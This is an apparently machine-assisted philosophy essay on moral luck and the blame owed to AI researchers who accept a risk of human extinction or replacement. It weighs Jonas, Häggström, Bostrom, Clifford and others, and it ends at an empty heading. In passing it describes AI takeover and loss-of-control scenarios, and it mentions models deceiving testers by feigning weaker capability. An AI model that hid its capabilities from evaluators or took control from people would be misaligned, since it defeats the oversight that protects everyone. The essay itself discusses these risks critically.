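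Enoch (2019), in *Playing the Hand You're Dealt*, holds that moral luck probably doesn't exist. His basketball coach is in much the same position as the person betting on the urn, but he uses the coach as a possible model for moral judgment, while Dupuy and Grinbaum use the urn as a contrast to it. Enoch distinguishes moral luck from plain luck that is morally significant. The child's death obviously matters morally, and it may give the driver new duties to the parents. We can accept this without thinking that he drove more recklessly than if the crossing had been empty.

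The two sides disagree about whether a moral judgment of someone's conduct assesses anything beyond the decision, given what the person knew. They can still agree about probability and accept that a sensible bet remains sensible when it loses. The driver example can't settle their disagreement, because Dupuy and Grinbaum report that people will judge him by the result, and Enoch could agree but think those people are mistaken.

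### Jonas's ban on staking humanity

Dupuy and Grinbaum take much of their ethics from the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas (1972) argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that earlier moral codes dealt with neighbours and contemporaries, and that nobody held people responsible for the distant, unintended effects of careful, well-intentioned acts. He thought modern technology had made this attitude obsolete because its effects were so large and so hard to reverse. He proposed a new imperative, that the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

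His later book *The Imperative of Responsibility* states the principle in gambling terms. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him as ruling out any action that stakes the "existence or essence of man as a whole". The word "essence" suggests that the principle also covers a future in which people survive but have lost all control.

Jonas didn't think he could derive this from Kant's test, which asks whether everyone could act on a rule without contradiction, because the idea of humanity coming to an end contains no contradiction. His own reason was that there can be no obligations without someone to have them, so we must first make sure that there will be "candidates for a moral order". He admitted that the ultimate basis for this could only be metaphysical.

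Both of our researchers violate the principle on the day they go ahead, and nothing later could show that they complied with it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that judgment has to wait. But Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy rather than private conduct, so it may imply that a government should have stopped the project without determining how much blame each researcher deserves.

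Taken literally, the principle also forbids too much. Almost any large undertaking has some tiny chance of contributing to human extinction, and so does rejecting a technology that might have prevented it. Dupuy and Grinbaum report that Jonas thought it had become morally irresponsible to handle such dangers by assigning probabilities to them. He preferred what he called a "heuristics of fear", which gives prophecies of doom priority over prophecies of hope, as Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. But many prophecies of doom are possible, and it is hard to see how anyone could set aside the far-fetched ones without at least a rough idea of their probability. The two researchers can't use this objection in their defence, since a one-in-ten chance isn't far-fetched.

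### Scientists who expect to be judged

Grinbaum has since considered how an individual scientist can live with knowing that later events may lead people to condemn their work. Scientists can't foresee everything people will do with a discovery, but if it causes harm, the public will call them thoughtless for not foreseeing that harm. Scientists who worry about this constantly won't be able to work well, but refusing to think about it at all really would be thoughtless.

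He answers that scientists should try wholeheartedly, an idea he takes partly from an eighteenth-century Jewish treatise on ethics. By this he means that their motives should be pure and that they should be completely absorbed in what they are doing, never acting out of mere habit. He thinks scientists who care more about trying than about succeeding can work calmly, even though luck may turn the public against them. But he accepts that if the work does harm, the public will be right to hold them responsible.

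One of Grinbaum's own examples makes the advice look risky for AI researchers. In a legend, the prophet Jeremiah builds a golem, an artificial man, that can speak. The golem warns him that when people meet in the street, they will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made the other person. Jeremiah had been so absorbed in building it that this had never occurred to him, and he unmakes the golem. He was lucky that the golem warned him and that he could still unmake it. Researchers whose system might replace humanity can't count on either. If they already know about the 10% risk, wholehearted effort may give them peace of mind, but it doesn't protect the people they endanger. On Talbert's view, being at peace with such a risk might even show too little regard for others.

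Martin Sand, another philosopher of technology, objects that it is unjust to judge scientists by their luck, and Grinbaum concedes that such judgments can be outrageously unfair. Sand's main example is Alexander Fleming's good luck in discovering penicillin. A rare mould happened to land on one of Fleming's dishes of bacteria, the weather turned from cold to warm at the right time, and the dish escaped the disinfectant. In Sand's view, what Fleming deserved depended on his skill as an observer, so an equally skilled scientist whose dishes stayed clean would have deserved just as much. Sand still defends giving Fleming the Nobel Prize, arguing that rewarding useful discoveries encourages other scientists to look for them.

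In a chapter of Placani and Broadhead's *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, Sand and Ibo van de Poel defend a version of the Control Principle that covers only blame. They use a fairly weak notion of control, which draws on an account by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, someone controls a particular consequence if they control an act and we could reasonably expect them to believe that the consequence *may* follow from it. The unlucky researcher knew that the project might replace humanity, and so meets this condition. The principle therefore seems to allow us to blame that researcher *for* the replacement. Sand would object to blaming the lucky researcher any less, since both had the same control over what they did.

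Incentives justify Fleming's prize, and in most dangerous professions they could also justify treating the unlucky more harshly, because people take more care if they expect a disaster to disgrace them. But the threat of disgrace gives no such incentive to researchers who fear that their system will kill everyone, because they know nobody would survive to disgrace them.

### Blame that nobody could express

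Suppose the same project goes ahead in 1,000 possible worlds, and in each it has a 10% chance of killing everyone at once. Humanity dies in about 100 of these worlds and survives in about 900. If people blame researchers only after a disaster, nobody ever blames these researchers, because the 900 worlds had no disaster and the other 100 have no people left. The same would be true if the risk were 1% or 90%.

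Drunk drivers are in a different position. If 1,000 of them each take a 10% risk of killing a pedestrian, about 100 will face blame for a death, or about 200 if the risk is 20%. Blaming only the drivers who kill someone is crude, but it gives all of them some reason to be careful, and a stronger one the more dangerously they drive.

If AI causes sudden extinction, nobody will be left to blame the researchers who contributed to the risk. So only researchers who took the risk and avoided disaster can be blamed once the outcome is known. Believers in moral luck can still blame these lucky researchers, but they could never express the extra blame they reserve for unlucky ones.

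Survivors may not be inclined to blame the people who contributed to the risk. In a talk on the survival of humankind, Dupuy observes that people find it hard to believe in a catastrophe before it happens. If they prevent it, it still seems impossible, and their efforts look useless in retrospect. It could seem just as impossible if nobody prevented it and it simply didn't happen.

Jonas worried that future generations have no influence over what we do now, and that by the time they can complain, "we, the culprits, will no longer be there". Sudden extinction would kill the culprits and the victims together, and the future generations would never exist to complain. Dupuy and Grinbaum want to make sure that our descendants can never say "too late!", but extinction would leave no descendants to say it.

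The unlucky researcher could still deserve blame even if nobody were left to assign it. If one of the last two people on Earth murdered the other and was killed by lightning a moment later, nobody could blame the murderer, who would deserve it all the same. In their chapter in Placani and Broadhead, van de Poel and Sand likewise treat a blameworthy person as someone whom it would be appropriate to blame, whether or not anyone does.

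They also point out that we can ask now whether someone would be responsible for a future event, if we imagine ourselves at a time after it has happened. We can therefore judge both researchers conditionally today, even if one of them will leave no judges behind.

Dupuy and Grinbaum could accept this if they mean only that the right judgment depends on the result, and they do say that people making choices now should anticipate a later ethical judgment. But if they mean that there is no judgment until someone makes it afterwards, their view has an absurd implication. Researchers whose system would kill half of humanity could avoid being culpable by making it kill everybody, because nobody would be left to condemn them.

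### Judges who survive a replacement

Replacement might also leave many people able to judge it. In Torres's scenario of a slow extinction without violence, the last generations would have decades to blame the people who built the system. Humans who had lost control could also blame the researchers, but they might struggle to judge them fairly if AI systems controlled what they read about the past. After a gradual loss of control, many might not agree that anything had gone wrong.

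AI successors could also be judges, if they are capable of moral judgment. They might have better evidence than any human court, including complete records of what the researchers knew and a much better understanding of why the system behaved as it did. But they would also owe their position, and perhaps their existence, to the gamble. AI successionists would presumably expect them to be grateful, but their gratitude wouldn't cancel the complaint of the people they replaced. They also wouldn't have to be grateful, just as people today can condemn a conquest even if they live on the land the conquerors took. Whether the researcher deserves blame doesn't depend on whether the successors care.

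The remaining possibility is that humanity keeps control, but largely by luck. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described how this might happen and called it "success without dignity". He thought there was more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if efforts to prevent one hardly grew and produced no surprising insights. Making roughly human-level systems do what people intend might turn out to be easy. Simple precautions, such as having AI systems look for dangers in one another, might work well enough. Safe systems might then greatly outnumber the dangerous ones and help to contain them.

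Karnofsky expected society to handle the risk from AI badly, with unreliable safety measures and reckless people inside even the best labs. He compared this to a bednet with gaping holes, whose owner may still avoid malaria. He still thought nobody should relax, because every bit of safety work would improve the odds.

If humanity survived, people might well celebrate everyone who had worked on the technology. But one engineer might have spent years making the system safer, while a manager at the same lab ignored the test results to launch sooner. People couldn't tell from the outcome which of the two had been reckless. They would have to care enough to investigate what each had known and done before the launch.

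## Arguments that imposing the risk is itself the wrong

People who hold the risk-imposition view think it is wrong to expose others to an unjustified risk whether or not harm follows. On their view, the lucky researcher had already wronged billions of people before anyone knew how the system would behave, so an investigation of what each person knew and did could stop at the launch. Judith Jarvis Thomson called a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk. It is hard to explain why imposing a pure risk is wrong without also condemning ordinary driving, which exposes others to risk too.

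### The taxi and the bridge

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a taxi ride. You are travelling with your two closest family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try jumping the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you would of course say no.

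Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release a model called GPT-5. The taxi example specifies the risk, but nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. A useful product does much more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion people could die instead of four. The driver also asked before taking the risk, which Altman did not. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

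The lack of a figure could also count in developers' favour, because the real chance might be far below 1%. Häggström answers that developers have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their safety tests can't show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation in which a model will be used. A model capable of deceiving its testers may pretend to be less capable than it is. Testing also requires running the model, which is already dangerous if it is good at manipulating people. He concludes that it is "morally impermissible" to go on building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't one day kill us all.

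OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no such catastrophe followed. If Häggström is right, that outcome doesn't vindicate the decision to release it, just as a safe landing wouldn't vindicate a taxi driver who jumped the bridge without asking.

### Eight thousand expected deaths

The simplest way to say what is wrong with a risk is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size. For a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, this gives

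0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single technical product.

Suppose one researcher's work adds one in a million to the chance that AI kills everyone. Each person on Earth then bears an extra risk about as large as that of a long drive, which most of us accept without thinking. Across everyone, that risk adds up to 8,000 expected deaths. Expected deaths measure how dangerous an action is, not why the person did it, so this total doesn't make the researcher as bad as someone who kills 8,000 people on purpose. If the researcher has also reduced the danger in other ways, only the net effect should count. But someone who knows that their work adds this much risk on balance needs a much better reason for doing it than finding the job interesting.

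Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that dismissing a chance just because it is tiny, as the researcher might do with one in a million, is a mistake in moral arithmetic. He thought we can often ignore tiny chances when little is at stake, but not when the stakes are very high or people will take the same chance many times. His example was nuclear engineers who ignore any component with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days. Similarly, if 10,000 AI researchers each add one in a million to the risk, together they add about 1%, or 80 million expected deaths.

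Expected harm has well-known problems as a complete account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that it doesn't allow for special caution about large disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies comes to 0.001 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die comes to only 0.0005, so we would have to prefer the second even if we especially wanted to avoid mass deaths. Minimizing expected harm can also be unfair to individuals, since it would mean exposing one person to a 90% chance of death (0.9 expected deaths) rather than a hundred people to a 1% chance each (1 expected death). This unfairness hardly arises for a risk of human extinction, which everyone bears together. But the problem with large disasters suggests that 8,000 may be too low a figure for how seriously we should take that risk.

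Häggström gives the figure "very serious weight" but won't condemn a risk on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to notorious puzzles. Including future generations makes the puzzles worse. By one of Bostrom's conservative estimates, 10 million billion people could still live on Earth, so a one-in-a-million chance of preventing all those lives would count as 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström now thinks including future generations is an impractical detour, since the people alive today already have enough to lose.

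The calculation works only for a replacement that kills people. If AI systems took control and left everyone alive and comfortable, the expected number of deaths would be zero, however likely that outcome was. Counting the people who lose control would again give 8,000 for a one-in-a-million chance, but it would wrongly treat the loss as a sum of individual losses. If 8,000 people lost all their political influence, the rest of humanity could restore it, but nobody could if everyone lost it at once. If half of a researcher's one-in-a-million risk came from replacement without deaths, the result would be 4,000 expected deaths plus a one-in-two-million chance of a loss of control that expected deaths don't measure.

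### Whether a pure risk takes anything from anyone

Expected deaths are not actual deaths, and if the researcher is lucky, nobody dies. Philosophers often discuss a smaller case of the same kind, in which a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. The gun doesn't fire, and you never find out. You have lost no time, health or peace of mind, so it is unclear what the friend has taken from you.

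One answer is that the risk itself was a harm. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein distinguishes "outcome-harms", such as a bullet wound, from "risk-harms", which people suffer just by being in danger. Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, disagrees. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) explains Perry's objection with an example. We may know from experience that about 25% of men who breathe a certain dose of a toxin at work will develop a severe respiratory disease. Only the workers who already have whatever bodily features allow the toxin to cause the disease will fall ill. On this view, the 25% describes the whole class of workers rather than the risk each one faces, and it makes no further difference to any one man's life.

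Perry's objection applies directly to the two researchers. If the system's design was harmless from the start, it was never going to harm anyone in the lucky world, and the 10% only reflected what the researchers didn't know. The objection assumes that prior causes determine the outcome, so it would be weaker if the outcome depended on real chance. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, similarly sees no moral basis for the statistical risks that regulators try to reduce.

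Maheshwari (2021) thinks risks can be harmful, but only through their effects, such as distress. AI distresses many people, and those who build it may owe them something for that. But distress can't be the whole complaint, because a company could then avoid the complaint by keeping its project secret.

The best case against the risk-imposition view starts from the claim that risks take nothing from anyone if they never lead to harm. Opponents of the view can add that our duty to others is not a duty to avoid creating risks. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) makes this argument about negligence law, describing the duty as one of taking care not to cause actual injuries. If morality works the same way, the duty exists to prevent injuries, and no one has a grievance against a person who caused none.

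But it seems people can wrong each other without making each other worse off. Someone who secretly reads your diary and tells nobody has wronged you, even if it never affects your life. So the objection shows at most that a pure risk is harmless. And even if the friend with the revolver didn't wrong you, he was willing to kill you for a few moments of fun, which on Talbert's view is enough to make him blameworthy. A critic of the risk-imposition view can therefore hold that the lucky researcher wronged nobody but still deserves a great deal of blame.

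### Rights, traps and masters

If a pure risk can be wrong without being harmful, it may be because people have a right not to face it. Perry himself accepts something like this. According to Steigleder, he thinks our interest in not being harmed is so important that it gives us a second interest, in being secure against harm, and that imposing a risk can infringe the rights that protect this second interest. Rahul Kumar says a drunk driver wrongs you because he has, without justification, "taken your life in his hands".

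John Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk on you reduces your autonomy, which depends on having enough acceptable options. He compares it to laying a trap. Even if you never step on the trap or learn that it is there, it has removed a safe path that you could have taken. A drunk driver likewise makes it unsafe to cross the road, whether or not you were going to cross.

In a 2018 review of Oberdiek's book for the online law journal Jotwell, Kenneth Simons praises the idea but doubts that people mind danger because it takes away options. In one of his examples, a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. It could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient does will make that more likely. The patient clearly has a complaint, but it isn't that some choices have become less safe. Simons also imagines someone firing a gun that will kill you only if you sit still, and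 someone setting up a device that will kill you only if you move. The device closes off nearly all your options and the gun only one, yet firing the gun is worse if you were planning to sit still.

The sponge is a good model for the risk that AI kills everyone, because an ordinary person can't do anything to avoid that risk. Oberdiek could say that the risk makes every option unsafe at once. But then the complaint seems to be about the danger of dying, and talk of options adds little to it.

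Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that imposing a risk can be wrong because of the relationship between the people who impose it and the people who bear it. In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Maheshwari and Nyholm think the company dominated the residents, meaning that it could interfere with their safety at will and with impunity, while the residents had no control over what it did. The standard example of domination is an enslaved person whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. He is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. So on their view, the company wronged the residents whether or not a car ever hit anyone.

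A company that decides for itself how much risk of human replacement to take has this sort of power over everyone alive. The account also applies to replacement that kills nobody. Humans who could never overrule a benevolent AI system would be living under a kind master, so a company that risks this outcome risks everyone's permanent domination.

The domination account is less helpful for judging individual researchers. An executive who can order a launch may dominate the public, but a junior engineer can at most help those who have that power. The account also implies that a company with unchecked power to launch a dangerous system dominates people even if it never launches one. That may be true, but we would then need another reason to say that launching is worse than holding back.

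### The paralysis problem

A strict right not to be put at risk would forbid almost everything. When a tenant makes toast, the chance that a neighbour will die in a fire rises slightly. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a probability of harm can be and still violate someone's rights, and philosophers are still looking for a good answer.

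The obvious way to limit a right against being put at risk is to set a threshold, below which a risk violates nobody's rights. Nozick found this hard to square with the rest of our thinking about rights, since stealing even a penny violates them. It is unclear why risks should have a minimum size if thefts do not. A threshold for each person's risk would also ignore how many people bear it. A one-in-a-million risk of death may be acceptable when someone making toast imposes it on a neighbour, but the same threshold would allow someone to impose that risk on all 8 billion people on Earth, with 8,000 expected deaths.

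Another answer is that people may impose many risks but must pay for them. Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it, so that someone with a good enough reason may infringe your right. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend David McCarthy's related idea that our practices of compensation reflect a basic norm of holding people liable for the risks they impose. The two researchers would then owe the same amount. But the person making toast would owe the neighbours too little to be worth calculating, and the researchers would owe more than anyone could pay. Even at only $1 million a life, a 10% risk to eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

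Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds serious practical problems with both strategies and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the idea of a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests rethinking risk instead of rights. Besides asking how probable a harm is, we can ask how abnormal it would be. A toaster fire would take an unusual malfunction, whereas a drunk driver can hit someone without anything unusual going wrong. Researchers who build a very capable system without knowing how to control it look more like the driver.

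Sven Ove Hansson's solution is a fair exchange of risks. He thinks that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right is often overridden. You may drive in my town because I may drive in yours, and we both gain from having roads. More generally, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination.

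AI development currently does poorly on Hansson's test. Most people impose no comparable risk on AI researchers in return. They may share in the benefits, but a subsistence farmer bears the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in an AI company, with no assurance of a comparable reward. An arrangement in which everyone owned part of the gains would be fairer, though even that might not make up for a 10% chance of extinction.

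The paralysis problem is a difficulty for any complete theory of risk, but it does little to help the lucky researcher. The chance that a drunk driver kills someone on a single trip is far below 10%, so any threshold high enough to let the researcher off would also let off drunk drivers.

### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualists hold that an action is permissible if nobody affected could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. They disagree about whether to assess people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a vaccine would save thousands of children and kill ten, and nobody can tell in advance which ten. *Ex ante* contractualists consider each child's prospects beforehand. Every child is more likely to survive with the vaccine, so nobody has good grounds to reject it. *Ex post* contractualists consider what actually happens to each child, and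 ten of them die for the sake of the others.

Johann Frick has argued against the *ex post* approach, which seems to rule out many valuable activities that are bound to kill someone eventually. Holm has replied that Frick's argument depends on an assumption that defenders of the approach can reject, and that the approach needn't rule out so much.

In our example, if only actual effects matter, everyone in the unlucky world has a complaint and nobody in the lucky world does, so *ex post* contractualism becomes an outcome-based view. A contractualist who wants to condemn both researchers should judge them *ex ante*. Extinction would leave no lucky majority, so the common worry that *ex ante* judgment sacrifices an unlucky few for the sake of the many doesn't apply here. The *ex ante* test is whether the gamble was a good one for each person, so it matters how much people stood to gain and whether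 anyone had asked them.

### Whom the researchers would have to ask

The taxi passengers can refuse. Häggström thinks this model of consent, familiar from medicine, doesn't extend easily to projects that affect everyone. If each of eight billion people had a veto, no large project could go ahead. If they don't have one, some people will bear the risk without having agreed to it, and Hansson would say this isn't informed consent.

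Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. This would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject, and he says we have had neither. He adds that society would need to give this consent even if nobody died, because the companies' plans would transform everyone's work and lives.

A vote would make the companies' power much less arbitrary, but it might not satisfy the people who lost. If two passengers in the taxi wanted to jump the bridge and the third didn't, the driver still shouldn't jump. We let majorities approve roads and power stations that will probably kill a few people, but the risk to any one person is tiny. It would probably be wrong for 51% of humanity to accept a 10% chance of death on behalf of the other 49%, many of whom would be children.

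Some people ask what right companies had to release models like GPT. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responds by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power or cars. Nobody did, and most of us are glad they went ahead. But the first printers had no reason to think they were taking a serious chance of ending humanity, so researchers who believe their project carries a 10% risk of doing so can't appeal to that precedent.

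### The Faust parameter

Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote the post in February 2023. In it, he also defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that we could all learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest risk of extinction at which someone would still let AI development continue. He says that Aaronson's reason for accepting some risk was the hope that AI would save us from other dangers.

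Some readers took the 2% as a prediction. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that he hadn't meant it as one, but then gave about the same figure for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 2% risk would amount to 160 million expected deaths. Someone might accept a 2% chance of their own death to learn how the universe began, and there would be nothing wrong with that. But their willingness doesn't justify imposing the risk on everyone else, since many people would rather see their children grow up than learn the answer. People also differ in how much risk they would accept. If several companies each act on their own leader's tolerance for risk, everyone has to live with the risk that the most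 tolerant leader will accept.

Häggström won't reveal his own Faust parameter, except that it is far below the current danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival model too. For 35 releases that each carry a separate 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

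1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51

so humanity would be slightly more likely to perish than to survive. To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 releases would have to carry a risk of less than 0.06%.

This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. The total could be much lower if one safe release is evidence that the next will be safe. Still, people could each stay within a limit that seemed reasonable to them and together impose a risk that none of them would have accepted, so a researcher who joins the thirtieth project can't assess the risk as if it were the first.

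### The case for taking the risk

The best defence of the researchers is that holding back would be dangerous too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks whether it would be wildly irresponsible to expose our species to a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and thinks comparisons with Russian roulette are misplaced. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. A superintelligent system might cure all diseases and reverse ageing. It might also help to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, so a world without it would have existential risks too.

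Bostrom starts with a simple choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. If it succeeds, their risk of dying each year stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone at once is *x*, launching increases life expectancy when

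(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 extra years, launching would be worthwhile only for risks below about 33%. But even that is well above the two researchers' 10%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacks this argument and an essay by Amodei that he thinks shows the same haste. He complains that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others to care about future generations. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving them for later work, and a comment in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* defends studying one part of ethics at a time. Häggström answers that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since he may not get the chance to publish the rest. He also thinks most people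 would angrily refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he now thinks a reasonable minimum would be the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

The omission matters a great deal to the surgery analogy, because a surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her even if the operation improves her chances and goes perfectly. Bostrom's calculation could show that most people would be wise to accept the gamble, but not that they have accepted it.

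Researchers can also usually wait, so most of them don't face a choice of "now or never". With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million expected lives, about as many as now die in 470 days. So if a year's delay reduced the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save more of the people alive today than would die during that year, even if AI would have prevented every death from the day of its launch. In Bostrom's more detailed models, which allow for this, launching at once is often best when the risk is low, but when it is higher, waiting tends to be better, typically for less than ten years. Researchers who want to use his argument therefore have to show both that their system might cure ageing and that they couldn't have made it safer by waiting.

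It also matters that the researchers would die with everyone else, but sharing the danger may not make them cautious enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent might be worth taking for humanity, and reaches the worrying conclusion that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. A person who hopes to live for centuries and cares little about later generations has much to gain from hurrying.

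Researchers often add that someone else would build the system anyway. Häggström's list of likely reasons why companies carry on includes this belief, commercial pressure, confidence in their own abilities and the belief that humanity will be better off if they get there first. He regards these as explanations rather than excuses, and compares companies that act on the first two to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison seems fair to a company that could slow the race and doesn't try. It may be too harsh on a researcher who joins the most careful company and actually makes a catastrophe less likely, because that person reduces the risk to other people. Whether a particular researcher did so depends on what the chance of catastrophe would have been without them, which is even harder to estimate than the chance itself.

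## Which probability estimate a later judge should use

In the original example, both researchers believed the risk was 10%, and the evidence supported that figure. Real researchers disagree widely about the risk, even when they have read the same papers. Someone judging a researcher later could use the figure the researcher believed, the figure the researcher's evidence supported, or a new figure that takes humanity's survival into account.

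### Ten miners and two shafts

Philosophers judge acts by three standards. The fact-relative standard uses the facts, whether or not anyone could have known them. The evidence-relative standard uses the evidence available at the time. The belief-relative standard uses the person's own beliefs, however foolish.

Derek Parfit used a case about ten miners to show how these standards can lead to different judgments. The miners are all in one of two shafts, and you have no idea which. Floodwater is rising, and you have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If you block the shaft they are in, all ten live, but if you block the other one, all ten drown. If you block neither, the water spreads out and only one miner drowns.

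The fact-relative standard requires you to block whichever shaft the miners are in, so blocking neither is certain to be wrong. The evidence-relative standard requires you to block neither, because that saves nine miners for sure, while picking a shaft saves five on average. Nearly everyone agrees you should block neither. It would be absurd to blame you for the one death, or to admire someone who tossed a coin to pick a shaft and happened to save all ten.

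The lucky researcher is like the person who tossed the coin, though with better odds. If the system's design was harmless from the start, going ahead was fact-relatively safe. A colleague who resigned in protest might even have done wrong in that sense, by delaying a useful product. This standard allows only two probabilities, 0% and 100%, so it amounts to an outcome-based view of wrongdoing. A judge can't use it to assess how reckless someone was, because nobody had access to the facts.

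To separate evidence from belief, we need two new researchers who both have evidence that supports a 10% risk. The optimist sincerely believes the risk is 0.1%, the pessimist believes it is 10%, and both go ahead.

| Standard | The optimist | The pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-relative | No risk if the system was harmless, certain disaster if it wasn't | The same |
| Evidence-relative | Took a 10% risk | Took a 10% risk |
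| Belief-relative | Took a 0.1% risk | Took a 10% risk |

The optimist isn't innocent even by the belief-relative standard. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. That is a hundredth of the pessimist's 800 million, but the optimist still needs a very good reason to take the risk. They may have one, since a smaller risk is easier to justify. The judge's choice of row in the table therefore matters a great deal.

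The evidence-relative standard seems right for advice and wrongdoing, but it fits blame less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case from the philosopher Gideon Rosen in which Dorfman kills his wife by putting arsenic in her tea. The chemist who sold it to him was well known for selling sugar as arsenic to would-be poisoners, so Dorfman had no good reason to think it was real. Judged by his evidence, he put her in much less danger than he thought. Yet he is surely as blameworthy as a poisoner with a reliable supplier. Similarly, a researcher whose evidence supported a risk of 0.1%, but who believed a bad argument for 10% and went ahead, was willing to take a 10% risk with everyone's life.

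So a belief can make someone more blameworthy than their evidence alone would, but it is less clear that a comforting belief can make them less blameworthy.

### Clifford's shipowner

The English mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), thought it often can't. He described a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, wasn't very well built, and has often needed repairs. People have suggested to the owner that it may not be seaworthy. These doubts make him unhappy, and he thinks perhaps he ought to have the ship overhauled, though it would cost him a lot.

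Before the ship sails, he talks himself out of his doubts. He tells himself that it has survived so many voyages and storms that there is no reason to expect trouble this time, that Providence will surely protect families leaving home for a better life, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders and contractors of dishonesty. He becomes sincerely convinced that the ship is safe. He watches it leave with a light heart, and collects the insurance money when it sinks in mid-ocean.

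Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity is no defence, because the evidence gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was sound. He had formed his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them.

Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound after all, and that she makes this voyage and many others safely. He asks whether this reduces the owner's guilt, and answers, "Not one jot." In his view, an action is right or wrong forever once someone has done it, and how it happens to turn out can't change that. He thinks the owner of the sound ship is still guilty and has only escaped being found out.

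If Clifford is right, an optimist who talked themselves into the 0.1% figure is guilty whether or not AI replaces humanity. Clifford rejects moral luck in results. He also denies that a sincere belief excuses the shipowner, because he thinks guilt depends on how the shipowner came to hold that belief.

Clifford considers the objection that only the owner's action was wrong, not his belief. The owner could have been certain the ship was sound and still had it inspected, because so many lives were at stake. Clifford agrees that certainty doesn't remove the duty to check, but he adds that people who have made up their minds can't investigate as fairly as people who are in doubt. A lab that tests its own model a week before a launch it has already announced has much the same difficulty.

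Clifford imagines another objector, who is too busy for the long study that would make him a competent judge, and replies, "Then he should have no time to believe." This is less harsh than it seems on a junior engineer who can't master the whole literature on AI risk, because it leaves the engineer free to have no opinion and only rules out a confident estimate of 0.1%. The engineer still has to decide whether to keep doing the work. Clifford accepts that we must sometimes act on probabilities before we are entitled to a belief, partly because we get evidence by acting and watching what happens. This is good advice for most experiments, but not for one that might leave no people to observe the result.

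The shipowner is easy to blame in one respect, because he had doubts and, Clifford says, "knowingly and willingly" worked himself out of them. Some optimists may never have had any doubts.

### Whether ignorance is an excuse

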